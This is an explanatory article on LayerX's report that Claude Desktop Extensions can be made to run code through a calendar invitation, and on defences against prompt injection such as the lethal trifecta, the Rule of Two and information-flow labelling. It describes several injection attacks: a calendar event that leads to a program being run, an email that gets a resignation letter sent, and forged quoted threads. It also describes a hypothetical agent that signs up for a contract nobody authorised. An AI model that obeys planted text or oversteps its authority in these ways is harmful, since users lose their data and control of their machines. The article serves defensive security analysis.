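# Usability against security in autonomous AI agents, and how vendors decide whether to patch agent behaviour

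## The Claude Desktop Extensions dispute and the concepts behind it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's request by calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function, such as reading a calendar, sending an email or running a command on the user's computer. The user states the outcome they want, and the agent picks the tools and the order. Most of an agent's usefulness comes from this freedom, but so does much of the danger. A stranger who can get text into the data one tool reads, for example by sending a calendar invitation, may be able to steer what the agent does with another tool. When researchers report such a case, the company behind the agent has to decide whether to change the product or treat the behaviour as normal. That decision is easier for ordinary software, because a security flaw there is usually code that does not do what its programmers meant.

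One such dispute began on 9 February 2026, when LayerX, a browser-security firm, published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Its researchers had connected the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to a Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the local machine. They then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download a program and run it, and Claude did so. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling.

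LayerX claimed to have found a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent. The flaw was of a serious type called remote code execution, in which an attacker elsewhere can run a program of their choosing on the victim's machine. LayerX also called it zero-click, because the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. That label is a little generous, since the user does have to type a request that makes Claude check the calendar.

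LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but does not explain how it counted them. It rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating flaws (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*).

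Geordie AI, another vendor, disputed the score of 10. Its *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* puts the severity at 7.6 to 8.0 because Claude Desktop cannot run code by default. The user has to turn on the calendar connection and sign in to it, separately install a tool that runs commands, and then ask Claude to act on the calendar. Geordie contrasts this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 that an attacker could exploit just by sending a request, without anyone at the other end doing anything. A 10 seems hard to defend for an attack that requires the victim to type something, though Geordie does not show how it calculated its own range.

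LayerX describes a demonstration and names no victim. *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the flaw as leading directly to harm, but the entry is labelled "AI generated" and cites no actual case.

When a vendor accepts that its software has a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Many flaws also receive a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number (Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228). LayerX cites no CVE identifier for its finding, and no patch followed. According to LayerX, Anthropic "decided not to fix it at this time".

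### How a calendar entry came to run code

Desktop extensions are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic started in late 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. MCP has spread well beyond Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the kits that developers use to build on it. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server, which is confusing because many of them run on the user's own laptop.

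A connector is an add-on that gives an agent tools for one service or program. A desktop extension is a connector that consists of a local MCP server, packed into a single file with everything it needs to run. Before Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions* (2025) introduced the format, people had to install developer software and edit configuration files by hand to set up a local server. Afterwards they could double-click the file and press "Install". The file names originally ended in .dxt, so press reports call the product DXT.

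Between the model and the servers sits the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. In this case the harness is the Claude Desktop app. The division of labour matters, because a model on its own only produces text. A run like LayerX's goes roughly as follows:

1. The harness passes the user's request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools.
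2. The model writes a call to the calendar tool. The harness carries it out and feeds the text of the events back to the model.
3. The model writes another call, this time to Desktop Commander, and fills it in with what it has just read.
4. The harness checks whether it has permission to make that call and, if so, makes it. The stranger's program now runs.

Tool chaining means using one tool's output to choose or fill in a call to another. It is an ordinary part of what agents do, as when an agent reads an email and then books the meeting proposed in it.

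The LayerX run is an attack because it uses prompt injection, in which the model follows an outsider's text as if it were the user's instruction. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro gives the usual explanation in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. He says current language models cannot tell content from instructions because everything reaches them as text.

LayerX stresses that its calendar entry used no disguise or clever phrasing, as a sign of how easy the attack is. The plain wording also shows how little information the model had to distinguish the attack from a real request, because the user could have written the same entry as a reminder to themselves. In that case, running the program might have been exactly what "take care of it" meant.

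LayerX also objects that desktop extensions run with "full system privileges" and without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Browser add-ons run in a sandbox. LayerX seems right that desktop extensions do not, and Anthropic mentions no sandbox in its pages on installing them. But "full system privileges" is an overstatement. According to Anthropic's documentation, an extension runs with the permissions of the user's account, which are narrower than an administrator's. On a personal computer this limit may offer little protection, because the user's account can open their documents and often their saved passwords.

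### Whether Claude asked for permission

The two companies also disagree about the fact of whether the user has to confirm the attack's actions. LayerX says the attack needs "no confirmation prompt". In an interview for CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), Paz said he had compared Claude's extensions with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He said the other products ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, but Claude's extensions do not.

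Anthropic's spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, responded that the attack works only on someone who has "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". CSO Online's reporter opens the article by saying that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts, which is hard to reconcile with Martinez's statement on this point later in the article.

The quarrel is about approval prompts, requests that the user allow an action before the agent takes it. Product documentation goes a long way towards settling what the default was:

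- In an October 2025 copy of a help page on connectors, some months before the dispute, Anthropic told users to review Claude's approval requests carefully. They were to click "Allow always" only for a server and tool they trusted "to run unsupervised".
- The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers uses Claude Desktop as its worked example. In a copy from June 2026, every action requires the user's explicit approval before it runs. The example there is a server that handles files, not one that runs commands.
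- An independent developer released *Claude Auto-Approve MCP*, an add-on whose whole purpose is to spare users of Claude Desktop the approval prompts. Nobody would have written it for an app that did not ask.

The October 2025 page contains one exception. In Research mode, which searches many sources on the user's behalf, Claude could call connectors without further approval. But Claude could not call local servers in that mode, so it could not have reached Desktop Commander.

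Anthropic's other products follow the same pattern. For instance, its service for running agents in the cloud sets MCP tools to "always_ask" unless the developer changes the setting.

Anthropic appears to be right that the app asked for approval by default. LayerX does not state which approval settings its researchers used. Most likely, they had already told the app to stop asking about the tools involved, which would explain why no prompt appeared during the attack and make the two companies' accounts compatible. It is also possible that the app failed to ask when it should have. That would be an ordinary but serious bug, and LayerX offers no evidence for it. The missing settings also matter for Paz's comparison with the other products, which is fair only if he had switched off their approval prompts too, or left Claude's on.

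This does not fully answer LayerX's objection. The firm holds that calendar data should not reach a command-running tool unless the user has given explicit and informed consent at least once. Someone who clicks "Allow always" has consented once, but only to the use of the tool. They may have clicked it while programming, thinking of their own requests, and never considered that a stranger's calendar invitation could supply the commands. The choice could also remain in effect after that work was finished. The developer of the auto-approval add-on warned users against a newly introduced "Always approve" button because users could not undo it at the time.

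### Anthropic's reasons, and reasons attributed to it

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks its product is meant to withstand. The company described Claude Desktop's MCP feature as a local development tool whose users choose the servers and set the permissions. According to Martinez, this means that users define the security boundary themselves. She advised the same caution as with any third-party software. She also said that prompt injection affects all language models, and that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were working on it.

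A different explanation has spread more widely. The Decoder, citing the researchers, reported that Anthropic left the behaviour alone because it matches a design that puts autonomy first, and because a fix would make the agent less useful by limiting its ability to combine tools. Anthropic did not mention autonomy or usefulness in its statements to the press. LayerX does not attribute the argument to Anthropic in its own report either, and remarks only in general terms that resistance tends to emerge when a fix would restrict what a model may do by itself.

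LayerX may well have heard the argument from Anthropic in private. But the evidence for this motive so far comes from LayerX, the other party to the dispute, so it is a mistake to quote it as Anthropic's stated position.

The argument need not be attributed to Anthropic, because others made it openly. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai and a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that nobody can "fix" agents' ability to chain actions together, since "That's their purpose." Geordie identified three possible fixes. Anthropic could switch off autonomous chaining, which in Geordie's view would remove the main reason to have the product. It could separate the privileges of different tools, which would break legitimate work that requires an agent to act on outside data. Or it could build a reliable defence against prompt injection, which nobody has managed to do.

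Part of Anthropic's reasoning is in tension with its earlier marketing. When it launched desktop extensions, Anthropic presented them as a way to make local servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It promised a curated directory from which people could install extensions with one click and without vetting code, and said its team would review submissions for quality and security. On a help page copied on 27 February 2026, less than three weeks after LayerX's report, Anthropic was still inviting users to browse "Anthropic-reviewed tools". Such a review can catch a malicious extension, but it doesn't address the problem LayerX demonstrated, in which two legitimate extensions become dangerous together. Non-technical users could hardly be expected to know the difference.

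### What has changed since

Anthropic does not appear to have changed the behaviour. Its *Release notes* for the Claude apps, which run to 12 November 2026, contain no entry about sandboxing desktop extensions or restricting what passes between tools. Documentation dated 1 December 2026 still describes extensions as running with the user's permissions and still recommends reserving "Always allow" for trusted servers.

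This evidence is not conclusive, because companies leave small changes out of release notes. The model itself may also have become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic has released several new models since February, and it now tells users that Claude has built-in protections against such attacks. LayerX did not name the model it tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on a later model.

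Most of the related changes give more control to organisations:

- From 28 May 2026, administrators on Enterprise plans could decide which connectors, and which individual tools within them, each role in the company may use.
- According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, in a copy from November 2026, owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual staff cannot override the choice.
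- Some companies run Claude Desktop with models hosted by another provider. There, Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* offers administrators similar locks on the servers they install for staff, local ones included. In June 2026 Anthropic also removed the option of installing an extension from a local file in these deployments. Ordinary users of Claude Desktop kept it.

An administrator could have interrupted LayerX's demonstration by requiring the command-running tool to ask for approval every time. But these settings apply to each tool separately, so an administrator cannot let the calendar and command tools both run freely while preventing calendar text from being used in commands. LayerX objected to this use of calendar text. On 5 November, Anthropic announced further security controls for Enterprise customers but did not connect them to desktop extensions.

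Extensions also seem to matter less to Anthropic than they did. In developer documentation from July 2026, Anthropic calls the format its "secondary distribution path" and recommends remote servers for its directory. Remote servers do not run on the user's machine, so this shift may shrink the problem over time. However, Anthropic does not present it as a response to LayerX.

Anthropic has not changed its general position. When OX Security, another firm, later reported a way to run code through MCP itself, Anthropic again declined to patch it and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

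### What the dispute leaves open

The two companies would probably still disagree even if both published everything they know about this case, because they differ on three questions that the facts of one case can't settle.

One question is how hard it would be to restrict an agent and how much usefulness it would lose. Geordie treats every available fix as either ruinous to the product or impossible. Paz thinks a fix is possible but would take weeks and a full redesign. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, does not accept that this is simply how agents work, because Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its programming agent. The release notes give him some support. Four weeks before LayerX's report, Anthropic had launched Cowork, an agent inside the same desktop app that runs in an isolated virtual machine, so the company was evidently able to isolate an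 agent. How much useful work an agent loses under such limits can be measured, but none of the participants offered a measurement.

The dispute is also about what counts as a defect. Ben Alta calls the behaviour "the architecture, not a bug". Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejects the idea that it is inevitable in autonomous agents, and attributes it to a young software company moving into an area it does not understand. Neither man disputes what happened, but they have no common test for when a product that works as its makers intended should still count as broken.

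The last issue is what users are responsible for. Martinez's statement makes them responsible for configuration. Paz replies that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who is responsible for each layer of security. Geordie, which is otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic, says that users cannot take on this responsibility without better ways to see which combinations of tools are risky. In February 2026, Claude Desktop users had approval prompts that they could turn off, along with advice to be careful about doing so.

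## Why combining tools makes an agent both useful and exposed

LayerX's calendar attack used the same mechanism an agent uses to do its job. Every agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for a meeting with Ana next week. The model chooses a tool, here a search of the user's email for messages from Ana. The harness adds the result to the context, the text the model works from, so Ana's email now sits below the user's request. The model then processes the whole context again and chooses its next step. If Ana wrote that she is free on Thursday after two and needs a projector, the model looks for a room with a projector on Thursday at two. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

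Outside text enters the loop whenever a tool returns something a stranger could have written, and it can then affect every later choice the agent makes. Ana's email supplied the day and the projector in this way, as the user wanted, but an attacker can supply instructions by the same route. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for defences against prompt injection, distinguishes two goals an attacker may have. One is to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for. The other is to make it call the right tool with the wrong details, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

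OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's browser agent that OpenAI found with its own automated attacker. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

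### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

"Send this file to Ana" is much easier to defend than "do what Ana's email asks". For the first request, the harness could work out the permitted calls before the agent reads anything from outside. The agent needs only to look up Ana's address, attach the file and send it. If some text later leads the model to try running a program, the harness can refuse because that call isn't on the list. For the second request, the harness can't list the permitted calls until the agent has read the email, and a system that treats the email purely as data leaves the agent with nothing to do. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defence for such tasks, uses almost the same example.

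Many requests fall somewhere in between. Ma and colleagues sort them into three classes:

- **Fully specified:** the user names the action and all its details, as in a request to change an address to a given street and number.
- **Param-open:** the user names the action but leaves some details to outside content, as in a request to pay the bill in a certain file.
- **Action-open:** the user leaves the action itself to outside content, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

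When an agent built on GPT-4o-mini with no defences was given a standard attack text, it did what the attacker wanted in 87.5% of the action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two classes. These rates are weak evidence about current products, because GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model and the same text almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.3% overall). The ordering of the classes is more informative, because it also appeared on Gemini 2.5 Flash and persisted under the weaker defences.

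Ma and colleagues argue that the riskier kind of task, the underspecified one, is typical, because users delegate the details. Government guidance supports this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which its British counterpart co-wrote, lists what sets agents apart from other systems built on language models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a passage in which the first item is "accomplishing underspecified objectives". Underspecified tasks are also likely to be common because someone who already knows every step can often write an ordinary script, which is cheaper and more predictable than an agent.

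Even routine tasks involve following instructions written by strangers. *AgentDyn* (2026), another set of tests, points out that most instructions an agent meets in outside content are harmless and helpful, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page. Older tests rarely included such instructions, so a defence could score well by holding the agent to its original plan whatever it read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that retrieving material has little value unless it influences the answer.

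A milder restriction would let the agent take a value of a set kind from outside text, such as a date or a web address, but never an instruction. This would allow the room booking, but tasks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) show where the restriction fails. In one group, an agent looks on Reddit for how to install vim-commentary, an add-on for a text editor. In some versions of the attack, the top answer links to a malicious copy of the add-on, and fake replies vouch for it. A person in a hurry might well click the link too. The restriction would not block it, because the agent is allowed to take a web address from outside text.

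### Seven permissions and twelve paths

The number of ways outside text can cause an action grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose a user gives an agent four tools that read outside content (email, calendar, web pages and shared documents) and three that act on the computer (editing files, running commands and changing settings). Text from any of the four sources can lead to a call to any of the three acting tools, so these seven permissions create 4 × 3 = 12 direct paths. Adding a tool for sending messages would create four more. With ten tools of each kind, 20 permissions would create 100 paths.

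Each of the twelve paths also carries ordinary work:

| Outside text from | Editing files | Running commands | Changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Save this month's invoices to the accounts folder | Rerun a report with the dates a client asks for | Set up the office printer from the IT department's email |
| Calendar | Make a folder for each of tomorrow's meetings | Open the video call for the next meeting | Silence notifications during meetings |
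| Web pages | Add today's exchange rates to a spreadsheet | Install a program by following its website | Fix the Wi-Fi using the manufacturer's support page |
| Shared documents | Copy a colleague's corrections into a draft | Run the tests on the team's checklist | Set up a new laptop from the company's guide |

LayerX's attack used the path from the calendar to commands. Closing all twelve paths would have stopped it, but the agent could then no longer have done any of the tasks in the table. It could still have summarised the inbox, or renamed files if the user dictated the new names.

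The count is a crude measure of danger. A path that ends in silencing notifications can do little harm, but a tool that runs commands can usually also do what the other two tools do. Closing only the four command paths would therefore remove the worst of the risk and keep eight of the twelve tasks possible. The count also misses some risks. An agent may save text from a web page into a file and read the file a week later, when nothing shows that the text came from a stranger. A single connector may also contain a whole path. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. The server could read reports that anyone may file, open private projects, and publish what it found.

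Combinations of tools can go wrong even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may have permission to pay that supplier that amount, so it tries to renew the subscription, even though nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

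### Why a filter cannot sort the instructions

A vendor might hope to screen the text and let only the good instructions through, rather than close paths. Ordinary software once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program passes them to the database to execute. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes anything in the data.

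In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A language model uses its context only to predict the next piece of text. Developers can label part of the context as data, which makes attacks harder, but nothing in the model enforces the label.

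A filter therefore has to judge an instruction by its wording, which is often the same whether the instruction is legitimate or an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a command to delete user data is routine when it comes from an administrator and an attack when it comes from a web page. For each of the 45 attack tasks in two widely used benchmarks, one of them constructed a situation in which a real user might want the same thing done. A few of these situations are far-fetched, since few people have a good reason to, for example, forward a security code to a "trusted partner". But users do change the payee of a regular payment or make a newcomer the owner of a software project, and both appear among the attacks.

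*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested the idea with pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email, the sender claimed that company policy had already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter made by Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The test is a little unfair to Prompt Guard, which was trained to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions", but it does show how much an attacker can do without such phrases.

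In another experiment, a Claude model wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message when its user had authorised it only to read. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, and the assistant treated the forgery as the user's own words. A filter that blocked such quotations would also block real ones, which are common in forwarded mail.

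Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize this by considering two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine request and one with a forged one. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. Any change to the agent's decision rule that lowers one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

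The proof does not show that such pairs always exist. An agent can sometimes tell the two apart by checking a digital signature, looking in the company's records or asking the user, though each check covers only some claims. The argument does suggest that a vendor will get further by relying on facts that an attacker cannot write into an email. For instance, the harness can record which tool returned a piece of text, regardless of the author named in the text.

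Experiments with filters bear this out:

- *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a filter that stopped every copy of the standard attack text. When the attacker could rewrite the text after learning which attempts had worked, it succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of action-open ones. On a to-do list, a malicious entry only has to look like another entry.
- *No More, No Less* (2026) studied agents that meet both useful hints and irrelevant instructions as they work. Filters that cleaned the tool results made agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but the agents also used fewer of the hints and finished fewer tasks.

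Defences that limit tool calls did better in *AutoDojo*, where three of them kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11% in every class of task. But on many action-open tasks, two of the three allowed only tools that read data, so the agent presumably left much of the to-do list undone.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which also persist. It expected to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals do. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that the comparison shifts responsibility towards users, since people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its agent.

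OpenAI's advice to users partly supports that objection. OpenAI told them to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The advice is sensible and would have helped against LayerX's attack, which began with "take care of it". But following it means giving up tasks that let the agent decide what to do, and those are a large part of the reason to have an agent.

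David C reached much the same view two weeks before OpenAI. He sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way SQL injection was. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. He advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

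The 2026 publications from OpenAI and the NCSC are about containing the damage. OpenAI's August guide tells companies to assume that the context is untrusted and to prevent it from "independently authorizing consequential actions". Under that wording, outside text can still prompt an action if something else approves it. In May, the NCSC said that agents were likely to offer significant benefits, particularly where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August it called for sandboxing, limited access and active human oversight, as MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports.

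*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation and process them together, as current language models do. The paper leaves open that a different architecture could keep the two apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) doubts that separation alone would be enough, because false data could still end up in a tool call, as the link on Reddit did.

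The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 it reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had made 720 prompt injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, against three recent Claude models in Claude Code. The models ran in auto mode, in which the software decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. None of the attempts succeeded. Willison, who relays the claim, wants more independent confirmation. He thinks auto mode could not stop an attack in which a software package's instructions say to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals data. Such instructions are normal in programming.

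Anthropic's result is consistent with the impossibility claims, because a defence can be imperfect and still fail very rarely. But the result does not establish how rarely this defence fails. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and these attempts were not independent because they shared 72 scenarios. Even a much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can email a million people.

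### Rules that limit combinations

If some injections will always succeed, the remaining option is to limit what they can do. Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection", proposed the best-known rule for this. He advises users never to give an agent all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak the user's data to whoever wrote the content. The rule excludes an assistant that reads and answers incoming mail, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the replies go to people outside.

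Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does roughly this by restricting network requests that could carry data away. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality.

The trifecta only covers theft. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files may ruin a user's week without sending anything anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by widening two of the categories. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

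- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with an imaginary Email-Bot. If it read mail only from trusted senders, it would miss a new customer. If it worked without sensitive data, for example in a test environment, it would no longer manage anyone's inbox. It could also write only to trusted recipients unless a person checked the draft. None of these versions could deal with a stranger's enquiry overnight, and Meta concedes that "highly sought-after" uses such as background processes fit the rule badly.

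LayerX's set-up had all three properties, so under Meta's rule it was acceptable only with supervision. Claude Desktop's approval prompts provided that supervision unless the user had turned them off.

In The Decoder, Udo Schneider of Trend Micro cites a stricter rule, which allows an agent only two of four capabilities at a time: external communication, access to sensitive data, processing of untrusted content, and long-term storage. Storage is on the list because planted text that an agent saves can take effect in a later session. But the rule also forbids some agents that seem fairly safe, such as a research assistant that reads the web, sends requests to websites and keeps notes between sessions but has no access to private data. Schneider says agents often use all four capabilities because this makes them more powerful, and he has little objection if people take the risk knowingly.

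David C instead recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level, an idea that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an email from Ana could then do only what Ana could do herself. This would have stopped LayerX's attack, since a stranger who sends an invitation has no right to run programs on the user's computer. It would also stop the agent from setting up the printer on the IT department's instructions, unless the department already had access to the computer. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the idea's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

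A vendor can apply any of these rules to a product it fully controls. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of data leaks he had collected by mid-2025, usually by blocking the route the data used to leave. Vendors cannot do the same when users combine tools from different makers, as MCP encourages. Willison thinks those users have to avoid the dangerous combinations themselves.

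## What automatic restrictions cost in completed work

Willison's trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two each take a whole capability away from the agent. Information-flow control aims to block only the tool calls that a stranger's text has influenced, so the agent keeps all its tools. The harness labels data by origin and secrecy, then blocks calls that the labels do not permit.

Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976, and two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, made it a serious option for agents. It comes close to what LayerX asked for, because it can keep calendar text out of commands while leaving both the calendar tool and the command tool switched on. However, the agent finishes fewer tasks by itself. Estimates of this loss range from none of the tasks to all of them, depending on the tasks, the model and the comparison.

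### How the labels work

Under information-flow control, LayerX's attack would go roughly like this:

1. The harness labels each piece of data as it arrives. The user's request is trusted. The calendar event is untrusted, because strangers can send invitations.
2. The labels spread. Anything the model produces from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, so once the event is in the context, every call the model writes carries the untrusted label.
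3. Before each call, the harness compares the label with a rule for that tool. Looking up another event is harmless, so the harness allows it under any label. Running a command requires a trusted label.
4. The command fails the check, and the harness blocks it or asks the user.

The harness never has to judge whether the event looks suspicious, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Microsoft, gives the general rule for combining labels. If data *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is the join of theirs, ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). For trust, the join is the less trusted of the two labels, so combining trusted (T) and untrusted (U) data gives T ⊔ U = U. For secrecy, a label can list the people who may read the data, and the join contains only the people on both lists.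 If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules are enough for most tools:

- **Trusted action:** the harness allows the call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. This suits payments, deletions and commands.
- **Permitted flow:** the harness allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may already read the data.

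A tool that sends messages can run if the agent has read no untrusted text or if every recipient is already entitled to see the content. The user can therefore tell the agent to send a private file to an outsider, but not after the agent has read a stranger's text. The second condition, permitted flow, protects only secrets, so an injected message that contains none could still go out in the user's name.

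Labels spread so readily that after an agent reads one outside email, it can do little without approval. CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work, an idea Willison published in 2023. If the user asks the agent to forward Ana's latest email to Ben, the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model passes the name to the sending tool without reading what Ana wrote, so its context stays trusted.

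If the task needs a fact from the email, such as a date, the planning model can query a second, quarantined model, which processes the email in isolation and stores the answer in another variable. An injection may corrupt the date, but it can't redirect the planning model because the injected text never reaches that model. A rule can also require trusted values for particular details. For example, a payment tool might accept outside text as the reference but not as the account number.

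Hiding the text from the model doesn't help with requests like "do what Ana's email asks". CaMeL excludes such tasks because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the model open the variable that holds the text, but the model's context then becomes untrusted, and its consequential calls fail the trusted-action rule.

If the labels and rules are correct, untrusted text cannot cause a forbidden call, however clever the attacker. No filter guarantees this. But someone has to write the rules for every tool, and the guarantee assumes that the tools are trustworthy. It also doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes.

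### Counting interruptions as well as failures

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the original CaMeL and FIDES papers show a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks on this benchmark.

Results from later tests of the same systems vary widely. With GPT-5 as the model, FIDES completed 57.1% of the tasks without human help, compared with 72.3% for an undefended agent. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for CaMeL. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30.3% of the tasks, compared with 67.4% for the undefended agent. With the newer Qwen3.8-Flash, it completed 29.1%, compared with 87.3%. Xiong and colleagues were presenting a rival defence and may not have got the best performance from CaMeL.

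Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair. A benchmark runs every call an undefended agent writes, as if someone had approved them all, but blocks any call from a defended agent that breaks a rule, with nobody there to approve an exception. Many real products ask for approval with or without labels. For example, GitHub Copilot's chat version in the Visual Studio Code editor reads without asking but requests approval for its other tool calls. In such a product, labels save the user work because the harness needs approval only for the calls it cannot clear by itself.

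The paper therefore proposes two measures of autonomy. Let *v*(*i*) be the number of calls in task *i* that need a person's approval, and *n* the number of tasks. HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for "task completion rate".

HITL load = Σ *v*(*i*), summed over the completed tasks only

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*

Suppose an agent completes all three of its tasks, and they need 0, 1 and 3 interventions. The load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. One task needed no interventions, so TCR@0 is 1/3. Two needed at most one, so TCR@1 is 2/3. All three needed at most three, so TCR@3 is 1.

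If the agent also failed a fourth task after five interventions, TCR@0 would fall to 1/4 but the load would still be 4. Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because they expect a user to give up on an agent that isn't making progress. This makes agents that fail often appear to need less intervention than they do. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8, compared with 59.4 for the ordinary agent, but it completed fewer tasks even with unlimited approvals (56.3% against 72.2%).

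The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, averaged over five runs. Prudentia is the paper's own agent.

| Model | Ordinary agent, unlimited approvals | Ordinary agent, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
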